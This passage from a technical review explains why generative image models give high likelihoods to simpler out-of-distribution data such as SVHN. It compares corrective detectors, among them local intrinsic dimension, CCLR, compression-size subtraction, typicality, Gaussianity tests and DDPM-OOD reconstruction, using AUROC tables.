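Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, based a detector on the difference between density and probability mass. They start from the idea that natural images lie near surfaces of far lower dimension than the space of all pixel values. The local intrinsic dimension of an image is the dimension of the surface it lies on, or roughly the number of independent ways it can change and remain the same kind of image. A point on a circle drawn on a flat page has local dimension 1, although the page has dimension 2.

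Kamkari and colleagues illustrate the argument with a three-dimensional model that puts nearly all its probability mass on a thin sheet and a tiny share δ on a thin thread far away. The sheet has spread σ in two directions and ε in the third, while the thread has spread σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The density at the thread's centre is about δσ/ε times that at the sheet's centre. With σ = 1, ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 10⁻⁴, the thread is 100 times as dense as the sheet, but only one sample in 10,000 lands on it. Each further direction in which the thread had spread ε instead of σ would multiply its density by σ/ε without adding mass.

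This also explains why the failure occurs in only one direction. A model trained on CIFAR-10 can assign high density to the simpler SVHN images while giving them almost no probability mass. A model trained on SVHN can't do the same for CIFAR-10, because high density over more dimensions would add up to substantial mass, and the model would then generate animals and vehicles.

To estimate the local dimension with a diffusion model, Kamkari and colleagues add faint noise to the image many times and compute the score of each noisy copy. A slightly displaced point has a score that points back towards the surface, at right angles to it. The scores of many copies therefore span the directions that lead off the surface, and what remains is the dimension of the surface:

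local dimension ≈ d − (number of singular values of the score matrix above τ)

Here d is the number of values in the image, and the matrix has one column per noisy copy. Kamkari and colleagues choose the cut-off τ so that the average over 80 training images matches a nearest-neighbour estimate, which requires no unfamiliar data. Their method needs more copies than the image has values, so one CIFAR-10 image takes over 3,072 runs of the network.

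The detector classifies an image as in-distribution only if its likelihood and local dimension are both high enough. The model places little probability mass near an image if the likelihood is low, or if the likelihood is high but the local dimension is low. The table shows AUROCs for diffusion models with likelihoods computed from the probability-flow ODE, and its third column gives the AUROC of the reversed rule.

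| Familiar against unfamiliar | Low likelihood flagged | High likelihood flagged | Likelihood and local dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.064 | 0.936 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 0.045 | 0.955 | 0.945 |
| CelebA against SVHN | 0.087 | 0.913 | 0.747 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.360 | 0.640 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.528 | 0.472 | 0.560 |
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.240 | 0.760 | 0.912 |
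| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.996 |

The likelihoods alone show the same inversions that Heng and colleagues found with the ELBO for CIFAR-10 and CelebA against SVHN. A loose bound cannot explain the inversions here, and more accurate ODE solver settings did not improve the results.

The combined detector does well in both directions between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which neither of its parts can do alone. Local dimension by itself scores 0.944 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.005 for the reverse. But Kamkari and colleagues compute the combined detector's AUROC generously. For each false alarm rate, they choose the pair of thresholds that catches the most unfamiliar images, which requires having those images. The combined detector's AUROC can therefore match that of whichever single threshold suits the dataset pair.

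A user would have to fix both thresholds beforehand, perhaps by allotting half of the false alarms to each. If the detector scores are roughly Gaussian, a rough calculation gives about 0.89 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.99 for the reverse, so most of the gain would remain.

It is less clear that the detector works because it measures local dimension. For the colour pairs with an inverted likelihood, flagging high likelihoods does about as well as the combined detector, and for CelebA against SVHN it does much better. A detector with two thresholds on the likelihood alone, evaluated by the same generous method, would score at least as high as the better of the two single-threshold columns. Only FashionMNIST against MNIST shows a large benefit from measuring dimension. *Devil is in the Details* (2025) also reports that the negative log-density measures the amount of detail in an image better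 than local intrinsic dimension does. The geometric account may still explain why the failure occurs, but the detector's results on colour images are only weak evidence for it.

### The dispute over estimation error

In the two-Gaussian example, the familiar distribution gives every unfamiliar point some density, which may not be true of real datasets. Zhang and colleagues argue that it isn't true of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, because nobody would expect to draw a house number from the true CIFAR-10 distribution, even with unlimited samples. If the two distributions don't overlap, the true density of a house number under CIFAR-10 is zero, a perfect model would separate the datasets perfectly, and any high likelihood for SVHN is an estimation error. They concede that the assumption of no overlap can't be tested.

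They also criticise the alternative view, that such images have a high true density but lie outside the typical set, the small set of outcomes that carries nearly all the probability. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the typical set for a long series of tosses consists of sequences with about 75% heads. It excludes the all-heads sequence, although that is the single most probable one. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability. The typical set's small size and high probability are therefore not enough to make it the right definition of "familiar".

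An estimation error of this kind can be almost undetectable. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the familiar distribution consists of a million equally likely images and the unfamiliar one of a hundred others. A model wrongly assigns one ten-thousandth of its probability to the unfamiliar images, divided equally among them, so each has probability 10⁻⁶ and each familiar image has very slightly less. The model therefore ranks all hundred unfamiliar images above all the familiar ones, but it generates an unfamiliar image only once in 10,000 draws on average. Its average NLL on familiar images rises from 13.8155 to 13.8156 nats, which is too small a change for any ordinary test of model quality to detect.

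Kamkari and colleagues reject the view that poor model fit causes the failure. They replaced the in-distribution test images with images generated by the model, which should fit it by construction. The likelihoods failed even more severely. For generated CIFAR-10 images against SVHN, the diffusion model's AUROC was 0.000.

Against CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.120 for generated images and 0.528 for real CIFAR-10 images, so the model gives its own images lower likelihoods than real ones. A model that matched the data perfectly would give both sets similar likelihoods. The mismatch may arise because the random denoising process generates the images while the likelihoods come from the ODE, and for an imperfect network the two describe different distributions. Slight residual noise in the generated images could also lower their likelihoods, since faint noise in SVHN images lowered Glow's likelihoods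 so much. Neither explanation shows that the model fits well.

The two accounts are close. Both assume that CIFAR-10 and SVHN don't overlap, so in both the model's density on SVHN is wrong in a region of tiny volume. That explains how a model can make the error and still fit its training data well, but not why the error falls on house numbers rather than on some other small set of images. Zhang and colleagues suspect the combination of network architecture and maximum-likelihood training. They trained a PixelCNN++ with an added penalty on the likelihood of unfamiliar images, and the likelihoods of familiar images did not fall. The architecture can therefore represent a model without the failure, but ordinary training doesn't produce one. This penalty requires examples of the unfamiliar data. For diffusion models, Kamkari and colleagues found no conclusive explanation of why training leads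 to the error.

### Tables and molecules

The failure should be rarer in data with few dimensions if simplicity in a high-dimensional space causes it. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a simple flow on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 columns. Flagging low likelihoods gave an average AUROC of 0.858, the best of fourteen methods. It fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, where eight of the other thirteen methods did too.

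Kim and colleagues start from an identity that holds for any model p_θ, familiar distribution P and unfamiliar distribution Q:

E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] = KL(Q‖p_θ) − KL(P‖p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

H is the entropy, which is low for simple data, and KL measures how badly the model fits each distribution. In the two-Gaussian example, the model fits P perfectly, so KL(P‖p_θ) is zero. The penalty for fitting Q badly, KL(Q‖p_θ), is 977 nats, but Q's entropy is 2,129 nats lower than P's, so the difference is 977 − 2,129 = −1,152 nats. Javid and colleagues' split of the denoising error has the same form. Kim and colleagues show that when the features are independent, a lower bound on the likelihood gap falls in proportion to the number of dimensions if the entropy advantage outweighs the penalty.

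One test of the effect of dimension reduced images to fewer independent components before training a flow. For CelebA against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.121 with 1,024 components to 0.471 with 30. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it rose only from 0.231 to 0.314. For SVHN against CIFAR-10, where detection normally works, it fell from 0.992 to 0.852. All three AUROCs moved towards 0.5, as they would if discarding components simply removed information.

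The two-Gaussian example also suggests that having few dimensions is not enough to prevent the failure, since its AUROC is 0.02 with ten dimensions and 0.2 with two. The proviso about entropy therefore matters at least as much as the number of dimensions. Anomalies in tables, such as a faulty reading or a fraudulent payment, may often be more extreme than ordinary records, while house numbers are plainer than photographs of animals. Kim and colleagues also point to a difference in intrinsic dimension. By one estimate, it is 0.4% of the number of pixel values for CIFAR-10, and between 39% and 81% of the number of columns for four tabular datasets they list. Tables therefore leave much less room for dense regions with hardly any volume.

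Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues (2025) tested a diffusion model's likelihoods on molecular data in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*. They trained the model on three-dimensional structures of proteins with small molecules (ligands) bound to them, held out seven protein families entirely, and computed likelihoods with the probability-flow ODE. Most of the held-out families got lower likelihoods than the training data, though with considerable overlap. Across eight test sets, a separate network that predicts how strongly a ligand binds also tended to have a larger average error where the median likelihood was lower (correlation −0.88).

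Those eight sets don't include the carbonic anhydrases, a family of enzymes whose 454 complexes had higher likelihoods than the training data. Graber and colleagues attribute this to simplicity, since these complexes have markedly fewer ligand atoms than the others. This is the same effect as in the SVHN result, but with molecular complexes instead of images. Size may also affect likelihood more directly here than it can among images of equal size. A complex with fewer atoms has a density over fewer coordinates, so its raw log-likelihood is not directly comparable with that of a larger one.

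Graber and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.951 for the carbonic anhydrases when they added 18 measurements of the path that each complex follows along the ODE. But they fitted their classifier to unfamiliar complexes as well as familiar ones, so it used information that an unsupervised detector lacks.

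## Correcting the diffusion likelihood

A diffusion model's likelihood bound is a weighted sum of its denoising errors at different noise levels. The individual errors hold more information than the sum, and a detector can use them to offset the likelihood advantage of simple images. Other corrections keep the sum and compare it with the image's compressed size or with the usual value for familiar data. Two other methods don't use the likelihood: one estimates how noisy an input appears to be, and the other checks whether a model maps the input to ordinary Gaussian noise.

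### What the loss measures at each noise level

When little noise has been added, the network has to tell noise apart from fine detail. In a patch of clear sky, nearly all the variation between neighbouring pixels is noise, so the network can estimate the noise accurately. In fur or gravel, noise and texture look alike, so the error is larger. The loss at these noise levels therefore depends mostly on how much detail the image contains, whether or not it resembles the training data.

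At strong noise the network has to rely on the shapes and layouts it learned in training, so unfamiliar content should affect the loss more. This fits the loss curves that Goodier and Campbell plotted for a model trained on FashionMNIST, where MNIST digits had lower loss than FashionMNIST images only at weaker noise levels.

### The complexity-corrected ratio

Goodier and Campbell turned this observation into a detector, the Complexity Corrected Likelihood Ratio (CCLR). They pick a threshold k between 0 and the last noise level T, and average the weighted loss over the levels below it:

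L_<k(x) = (1/k) Σ_{t<k} w(t) · ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖₁, with w(t) = 0.5 + t/T

The detector score is the difference between this partial loss and the whole loss:

CCLR(x) = L_<k(x) − L_<T(x)

A low value marks the image as unfamiliar. The score is called a ratio because subtracting log-likelihoods is equivalent to dividing likelihoods. Jie Ren and colleagues had earlier divided a model's likelihood by that of a second model, trained to capture background statistics. CCLR replaces the second model with the loss at faint noise.

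Subtracting the whole from a part looks odd, but some algebra makes it clearer. The whole loss is itself an average of the loss below k and the loss above k, in proportion to the number of levels in each. Substituting this gives

CCLR(x) = (1 − k/T) · (L_<k(x) − L_>k(x))

so the detector compares an image's loss at faint noise with its loss at strong noise. Suppose that k is halfway, and that a familiar photograph has an average loss of 0.30 below k and 0.10 above it. A plain, unfamiliar image has 0.15 and 0.12. The whole losses are 0.20 and 0.135, which wrongly makes the plain image look more familiar. The CCLR values are 0.10 and 0.015, which puts the two in the right order.

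The calculation for one image has four steps:

1. Make 100 copies of the image, add noise at 100 evenly spaced levels, and run the network on each copy.
2. Average the weighted errors to get the whole loss.
3. Repeat the batch T/k times with fresh noise and keep only the levels below k, so that the partial loss also rests on about 100 measurements. The repeated errors at each level go through a log-sum-exp, which for nearly equal errors is close to their average plus a constant.
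4. Subtract the whole loss from the partial loss.

This takes 300 runs of the network when k is half of T and, as written, 2,100 when k is a twentieth of T. The detector discards most of those 2,100 runs.

Goodier and Campbell tried five thresholds:

| Familiar against unfamiliar | Whole loss | k/T = 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.784 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
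| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.941 | 0.964 | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.947 |

For each pair, they highlighted a threshold with the highest AUROC on the test images, which someone without examples of the unfamiliar data could not do. The choice makes little difference here, since fixing k/T at 1/10 for both pairs would give 1.000 and 0.960. With 1,000 images from each dataset, chance moves an AUROC near 0.96 by about 0.005. The size of the improvement on CIFAR-10 against SVHN is harder to judge, because the 0.941 for the whole loss may come from a reversed score.

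A bigger concern is that the simpler dataset is the unfamiliar one in both pairs. CCLR treats a high loss at faint noise as a sign of familiarity, so it gives detailed images higher scores. For example, a model trained on plain images might have losses of 0.12 at noise levels below k and 0.06 above k on a familiar image, and 0.35 and 0.14 on a detailed, unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar image has higher losses both below and above k, but its CCLR is 0.105, compared with 0.03 for the familiar image, so the detector would accept it. Goodier and Campbell report no CCLR results for SVHN against CIFAR-10, where this problem could appear.

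A simpler use of the profile is to leave out the extreme levels. *Diffuse to Detect* (2026), which screens integrated circuits for faults, averages the squared noise-prediction error over a fixed grid of mid-range levels. But the levels that help depend on the kind of anomaly. *TASTE* (2026) describes a detector that combines a diffusion model's score with a classifier, and tests it on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured products with defects. The AUROC for locating defective pixels fell as the noise level rose, although average precision improved. Scratches are fine details, so leaving out the low noise levels can remove the evidence for them.

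### Subtracting the compressed size

Joan Serrà and colleagues proposed a correction in 2019 that measures complexity outside the model. It compresses the image with a general-purpose algorithm such as PNG and subtracts the file size from the NLL, with both in bits:

S(x) = NLL(x) − C(x)

A high S indicates an unfamiliar image. Any lossless compressor that encodes an image in C bits implies a probability of about 2^−C for it, so S compares the trained model with a generic model of images. Both models give an image of a house number a short code, and subtracting one code length from the other should cancel what the models have in common.

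Heng and colleagues applied this to their diffusion likelihoods. The table gives the corrected AUROCs, with familiar datasets in the rows.

| Familiar | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | CelebA | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | – | 0.519 | 0.921 | 0.516 | 0.553 |
| SVHN | 0.080 | 0.100 | – | 0.028 | 0.174 |
| CelebA | 0.485 | 0.510 | 0.972 | – | 0.559 |

The correction fixes detection for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but it lowers the score on the reverse pair from 0.990 to 0.080. The average over the twelve pairs falls from 0.689 to 0.451, slightly worse than guessing.

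A comparison of average values shows why the failure moves. Let G_C be the amount by which the average NLL of CIFAR-10 exceeds that of SVHN under the CIFAR-10 model, and let G_S be the same difference under the SVHN model. Let c be the amount by which the average compressed size of CIFAR-10 images exceeds that of SVHN images. After the subtraction, the CIFAR-10 model gives SVHN the higher average S only if c is larger than G_C. The SVHN model gives CIFAR-10 the higher average S only if c is smaller than G_S. To work in both directions, the compressor has to satisfy

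G_C < c < G_S

The width of this window, G_S − G_C, is the number of extra bits the SVHN model needs for CIFAR-10 images compared with the CIFAR-10 model, plus the number of extra bits the CIFAR-10 model needs for SVHN images compared with the SVHN model. The window is narrower when the two models have learned more similar distributions.

Heng and colleagues' results suggest that c lay above the window, probably because a general-purpose compressor encodes texture less efficiently than a trained network, so file size grows faster with detail than the NLL does. Subtracting the full file size then gives detailed images the advantage that simple ones had before. When datasets have similar complexity, there is little bias to remove, and CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 stays near 0.52.

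*The Signal in the Noise* applied the same correction, with PNG, to a continuous normalizing flow trained by flow matching, a close relative of a diffusion model. In flow matching, a network learns the direction from noise to image at every point on a straight line between them. The correction raised CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.105 to 0.782 and lowered the reverse pair from 0.980 to 0.729, a milder version of the same trade-off.

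For CelebA against SVHN, however, it lowered the AUROC from 0.179 to 0.077, whereas Heng and colleagues' correction raised it from 0.105 to 0.972. These results are hard to reconcile, because subtracting file size should help whenever the unfamiliar images are simpler. The two groups may have shrunk the CelebA photographs or measured their file sizes differently, which might explain the discrepancy. If so, the correction depends heavily on details unrelated to the generative model.

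### Distance from the usual likelihood

The two-sided typicality score needs no compressor, only the usual NLL of familiar data. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* applies it to a cascade of two diffusion models. A wavelet transform splits each 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image into a 16 × 16 coarse version and a set of fine details, by taking sums and differences within each block of four pixels. The transform neither stretches nor squeezes space, so the log-likelihood is simply a sum:

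log p(x) = log p(coarse) + log p(detail | coarse)

A separate diffusion model bounds each term. On CIFAR-10, this wavelet cascade reached 2.35 bits per dimension, against 2.49 for the single-stage model it builds on. Its typicality score had an AUROC of 0.74 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.53 for the single-stage model and 0.43 for a cascade with a looser likelihood bound that uses ordinary shrunken copies of the images. The wavelet cascade scored 1.0 against blank images and random noise.

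The cascade may still give SVHN high likelihoods, even though its typicality score on SVHN is better. If SVHN has the higher likelihoods in both cases, then by the earlier Gaussian formula for two-sided tests, a² + (1 − a)², 0.74 corresponds to a one-sided AUROC of about 0.15 and 0.53 to about 0.38. The better typicality score would then come from a more strongly inverted likelihood. Measurement noise may also have affected the scores, since the detector estimated each bound from only 20 random samples and detection improved with more.

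In *The Signal in the Noise*, the flow-matching model's typicality results match the formula well when the two likelihood distributions lie far apart. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the one-sided AUROC was 0.105, from which the formula gives a typicality AUROC of 0.81, and the measured value was 0.790. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, the score fell to 0.421, worse than guessing, because the CelebA likelihoods cluster more tightly around the typical CIFAR-10 value than CIFAR-10's own likelihoods do.

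In the SVHN test, most of the images flagged most strongly were simple CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds. CIFAR-10 is so varied that it contained both the highest and the lowest likelihoods in the test. A two-sided rule therefore has another weakness, since it rejects some of the plainest CIFAR-10 images before any of the house numbers in SVHN.

### How noisy an input appears to be

*On Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (Livernoche, Jain et al., 2023) replaces the likelihood with an estimate of how much noise an input contains. Its method, diffusion time estimation, treats every input as if it were a training example with an unknown amount of noise added. It would take a lot of noise to turn a training example into an input far from all the training data, so a high estimate marks an anomaly.

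For a training set of points x_i in d dimensions, with all noise variances σ² equally likely beforehand, the probability of each variance given an input x is

p(σ² | x) ∝ Σ_i σ^(−d) · exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / 2σ²)

The nearest training point contributes most to the sum. If r is the distance to that point and one ignores the others, the result is an inverse gamma distribution, which peaks at

σ² = r² / d

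The estimated noise level is thus the squared distance to the nearest training example, divided by the number of dimensions. Livernoche and colleagues found that averaging over several neighbours works better, and note that the method then ranks inputs as a k-nearest-neighbours detector does, apart from small differences in how the distance is defined. *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Anomaly Detection* (2025) lists the method among density-based detectors, but it measures distance at least as much as density.

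Searching the whole training set for neighbours is slow, so they also trained networks to estimate the noise level. They added noise to training examples at levels chosen at random from 300 possibilities, and the network learned to predict the level. The most accurate version sorts the levels into seven bins and outputs a probability for each. Judging an input takes one run of the network and no denoising.

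They tested the method on ADBench, a benchmark of 57 datasets of tabular data and of feature vectors that pretrained networks extracted from images and text. When trained only on normal examples, the method had a higher average AUROC than every competing method except k-nearest neighbours. It also beat a diffusion model that scores inputs by reconstruction error, and ran orders of magnitude faster. On image datasets, it did better with features from a pretrained network than with raw pixels.

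That last result matters for the SVHN problem because distances between raw pixels also favour simple images. In the earlier example of two Gaussians, where the unfamiliar data have a quarter of the variance, the squared distance to a random training point, divided by d, averages 1 + 1 = 2 for a familiar input and 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 for an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar inputs therefore appear less noisy than the familiar ones, and the detector fails as the likelihood did. A network trained on photographs might behave similarly, since a clean house number has little fine grain that the network could treat as noise.

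*Beyond Fixed Horizons* (2025) measures time by simulation instead. It describes a random process that carries an input towards the data distribution and stops when a large score indicates that it has arrived. The detector averages the duration over several runs and flags the input if the average exceeds a threshold. Running the process repeatedly takes far more computation than a single network prediction, but the duration can be interpreted directly as distance from the data.

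### Testing whether the noise looks Gaussian

A continuous flow also maps images back to noise. If it has learned the familiar distribution perfectly, familiar images become vectors of independent standard Gaussian values. *The Signal in the Noise* uses this to test a single image. A CIFAR-10 image becomes 3,072 values, which is enough to check whether they look like independent draws from a single Gaussian.

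The first of its two statistics, Anderson–Darling, compares the distribution of the numbers with the standard Gaussian, giving extra weight to the tails. It detects a wrong average, spread or shape, but not spatial patterns, because it does not depend on where the numbers sit in the image. The second statistic, the standard deviation of the power spectrum divided by its mean, detects those patterns. It is about 1 for pure noise, and regular patterns such as stripes or checkerboards raise it.

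The detector converts each statistic into the share of familiar validation images that score no higher, and takes the larger of the two:

S(x) = max(F_AD(x), F_CV(x))

In the two-Gaussian example, a perfect flow would leave the data unchanged. The unfamiliar vectors would still have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, so the first statistic would easily detect them despite their higher density. The table compares the test with the likelihood and its corrections on the same flow-matching models.

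| Familiar against unfamiliar | Likelihood | Minus PNG size | Typicality | Gaussian test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| SVHN against CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
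| CelebA against SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

Only the Gaussian test stayed above 0.9 in both directions between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, using the same rule each time. It also had the best average on CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage, at 0.85 against 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for the likelihood. Its weakest result there was 0.60, for reduced contrast. The test takes less computation than a likelihood because it requires the path to noise but not the volume correction along the way.

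A user can set the false alarm rate with familiar images alone. *The Signal in the Noise* proves a loose limit on how far the true rate can exceed the chosen one. With 5,000 calibration images and 95% confidence, the limit is about 15 percentage points. The measured rates on CIFAR-10 were much closer to the chosen ones.

The test assumes that the network maps familiar images to Gaussian noise, but for some images it doesn't. Large areas of plain background remain visible in the noise vectors of both CIFAR-10 photographs and SVHN house numbers, and the first statistic flags such images in both datasets. The network's architecture probably causes this. Some of the test's success on SVHN may come from this defect, since plain areas are common in house numbers, but across CIFAR-10 as a whole the test's score showed no strong relationship with compressed file size.

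## Reconstruction from a hundred noise levels

Reconstruction-based detectors compress or damage an input, restore it with a model trained on familiar data, and measure how far the result is from the original. They use this difference, called the reconstruction error, instead of a probability. If the model has learned to restore only familiar images, a large error marks an input as unfamiliar. *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Nachev and colleagues, 2022) describes such a detector, DDPM-OOD, built from a diffusion model.

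### The bottleneck problem

Most earlier reconstruction detectors used autoencoders. An autoencoder's encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, and its decoder turns the list back into an image. The list acts as a bottleneck. If it is long enough to hold everything in the image, the network can copy its input, and it will copy unfamiliar images just as well. If the list is too short, the network reconstructs even familiar images poorly.

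Graham and colleagues found no bottleneck width that suited every pair of datasets. Narrowing the bottleneck raised an autoencoder's AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST from 0.750 to 0.951, but lowered it for CIFAR-10 against CelebA from 0.753 to 0.664. Choosing between the two widths would require examples of the unfamiliar data. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the autoencoders scored 0.032 and 0.027, inverting the ranking even more strongly than the likelihoods did. *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?* (2022) notes that most papers justify the bottleneck only by analogy, without testing an autoencoder that lacks one.

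An autoencoder with a very narrow bottleneck can still reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, give the example of training points that all lie on a diagonal line in a plane. One number can describe a position on the line, so the bottleneck needs only one dimension. If the training points all lie between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the network may also reconstruct (1000, 1000) perfectly, because that point is on the same line. They prove that for linear autoencoders, perfectly reconstructed points exist at any distance from the training data.

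### Noise as an adjustable bottleneck

In a diffusion model, noise can serve as the bottleneck. A little noise hides only fine detail, while the strongest noise hides everything, so the model generates a new image unrelated to the input. The user sets the amount of noise when testing an image, so one trained network can act as a bottleneck of any width.

Dieleman (2022), in *Diffusion models are autoencoders*, explains why stronger noise hides larger features, even though it affects every pixel independently. A large shape covers many pixels, and combining them averages out much of the noise. The noise in an average of 256 pixels is a sixteenth as strong as in a single pixel, so a shape of that size remains detectable under much stronger noise than a one-pixel detail does.

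Noise also offers some protection against the failure that Bouman and Heskes describe. An ideal denoiser returns an average of familiar images, so its output can't lie far outside the familiar data, and a distant input can't come back unchanged. This doesn't help with unfamiliar inputs that lie among the familiar data, as plain, low-contrast images may.

Using a single noise level would bring back the tuning problem. Graham and colleagues tested this with an adaptation of AnoDDPM, which detects localised anomalies by reconstructing an image from one noise level and measuring the pixel error. Starting from level 250 of 1,000, the adaptation scored 0.378 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.904 for the reverse. Starting from level 500 raised the first score to 0.510 but lowered the second to 0.748. DDPM-OOD therefore reconstructs each image from many levels and combines the results.

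### The procedure

The diffusion model trains on familiar images with the usual loss, L_simple. To judge an input x, the detector then takes these steps:

1. Make 100 noised copies of x, at levels 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 1,000.
2. Denoise each copy step by step until it is a clean image.
3. Compare each of the 100 reconstructions with x in two ways, by mean squared error (MSE) and by LPIPS. This gives 200 measurements.
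4. Convert each measurement m to a Z-score, z = (m − μ)/s. Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the same measurement, at the same noise level, over a validation set of familiar images.
5. Average the 200 Z-scores. A high average marks x as unfamiliar.

MSE compares images pixel by pixel. LPIPS compares the features that a pretrained image network computes from them. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, designed it because pixel differences often disagree with human judgement. Blurring, for example, changes an image's appearance a lot but its pixel values only a little. LPIPS is defined as

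d(x, x̂) = Σ_l (1 / H_l W_l) Σ_{h,w} ‖ w_l ⊙ (y_l,hw − ŷ_l,hw) ‖²

where y_l,hw is the vector of features that layer l computes for x at position (h, w), scaled to length 1, and ŷ_l,hw is the same for the reconstruction x̂. The weights w_l set the importance of each feature, and H_l and W_l are the height and width of the layer. DDPM-OOD uses AlexNet, a photograph classifier, as the network.

The Z-scores stop the noisiest levels from dominating the average. Suppose that familiar images have an MSE of 0.010 ± 0.002 from level 100 and 0.50 ± 0.10 from level 900, while a new input has MSEs of 0.016 and 0.52 respectively. The raw excess is larger at level 900 (0.02 against 0.006), but it is well within the normal variation there. The Z-scores are 3 at level 100 and 0.2 at level 900, so level 100 counts for more.

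With the original sampler, reconstructing an image from level t takes t runs of the network, so reconstructing it from all hundred levels would take 10 + 20 + … + 1,000 = 50,500 runs. Graham and colleagues used PLMS, a faster sampler that covers ten levels in each step. This reduces the total to 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 runs, about as many as the original sampler needs to generate five images.

### Results on photographs and flipped images

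DDPM-OOD scored 0.979 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.990 for the reverse, using the same rule in both directions. It also scored 1.000 for CelebA against SVHN and 0.974 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, two other pairs on which likelihoods fail. Its lowest score between different datasets was 0.685, for CIFAR-10 against CelebA.

Graham and colleagues also used flipped copies of each familiar dataset as unfamiliar data. "Upside down" here means a reflection from top to bottom.

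| Familiar | Upside down | Mirrored left to right |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.886 | 0.651 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.632 | 0.505 |
| CelebA | 0.933 | 0.503 |
| SVHN | 0.582 | 0.616 |

Some of these low scores are reasonable. A mirrored face is still an ordinary face, and a car can point either way, so a good detector should score about 0.5 on mirrored CelebA and CIFAR-10 images. The low SVHN scores are harder to justify. Some digits, such as 0 and 8, still look normal after either flip, but a reflected 2, 4 or 7 is no longer an ordinary digit, and the detector misses most of the difference.

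Flipped images also control for image complexity. Flipping leaves an image's colours, contrast and amount of detail unchanged, so a detector that responded only to complexity would score about 0.5. DDPM-OOD scores 0.933 on upside-down faces, so it also responds to how an image is arranged.

### Results on MedNIST scans

MedNIST contains 10,000 small medical images in each of six classes: hand X-rays, chest X-rays, abdominal CT, chest CT, head CT and breast MRI. Graham and colleagues trained a model on each class and tested it against the other five. The AUROCs ranged from 0.993 to 1.000 at 64 × 64 pixels, and from 0.995 to 1.000 when they enlarged the images to 128 × 128.

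They suggest that larger images help because the model can still reconstruct them from stronger noise, so more of the 100 levels are useful. The task is also easy, since a hand X-ray looks nothing like a head CT, and even the plain autoencoder scored between 0.895 and 0.994 at the smaller size. These results don't show whether the method could detect a subtle abnormality within one type of scan.

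### Using fewer reconstructions

Graham and colleagues reduced the computation by starting from fewer noise levels or leaving out the noisiest ones. The table shows four of their fifteen tests.

| Starting levels | Network runs | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CelebA | FashionMNIST against MNIST | SVHN against upside-down SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, up to 1,000 | 5,050 | 0.979 | 0.685 | 0.974 | 0.582 |
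| 25, up to 1,000 | 1,225 | 0.976 | 0.662 | 0.967 | 0.579 |
| 13, up to 1,000 | 637 | 0.972 | 0.639 | 0.954 | 0.570 |
| 2 | 66 | 0.918 | 0.465 | 0.390 | 0.514 |
| 40, up to 400 | 820 | 0.929 | 0.505 | 0.932 | 0.636 |
| 20, up to 200 | 210 | 0.908 | 0.456 | 0.697 | 0.627 |

Using 25 reconstructions instead of 100 lowered the average AUROC over all fifteen tests by only 0.006, and using 13 lowered it by 0.015. Neighbouring noise levels evidently give much the same information.

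The choice of range matters more. Without the noisier levels, the detector can no longer tell CelebA faces from CIFAR-10 photographs, and it does worse on MNIST digits. This fits Goodier and Campbell's finding that digits have a higher loss than clothing only when the noise is strong. On upside-down house numbers, though, the detector does better without the noisier levels. No reduced range beats the full one on average, so keeping all the levels is reasonable when it isn't known what the unfamiliar data will look like.

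Even 637 runs may be too slow for some uses. Graham and colleagues consider the method suitable for medical imaging, where a delay of minutes may be acceptable, but less so for self-driving cars. Running the reconstructions in parallel would shorten the wait to the time of the longest reconstruction, which takes 100 steps.

### Pixel error and LPIPS separately

The most revealing test compares MSE and LPIPS on their own, with everything else unchanged.

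| Familiar against unfamiliar | MSE only | LPIPS only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.402 | 0.985 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.703 | 0.505 | 0.685 |
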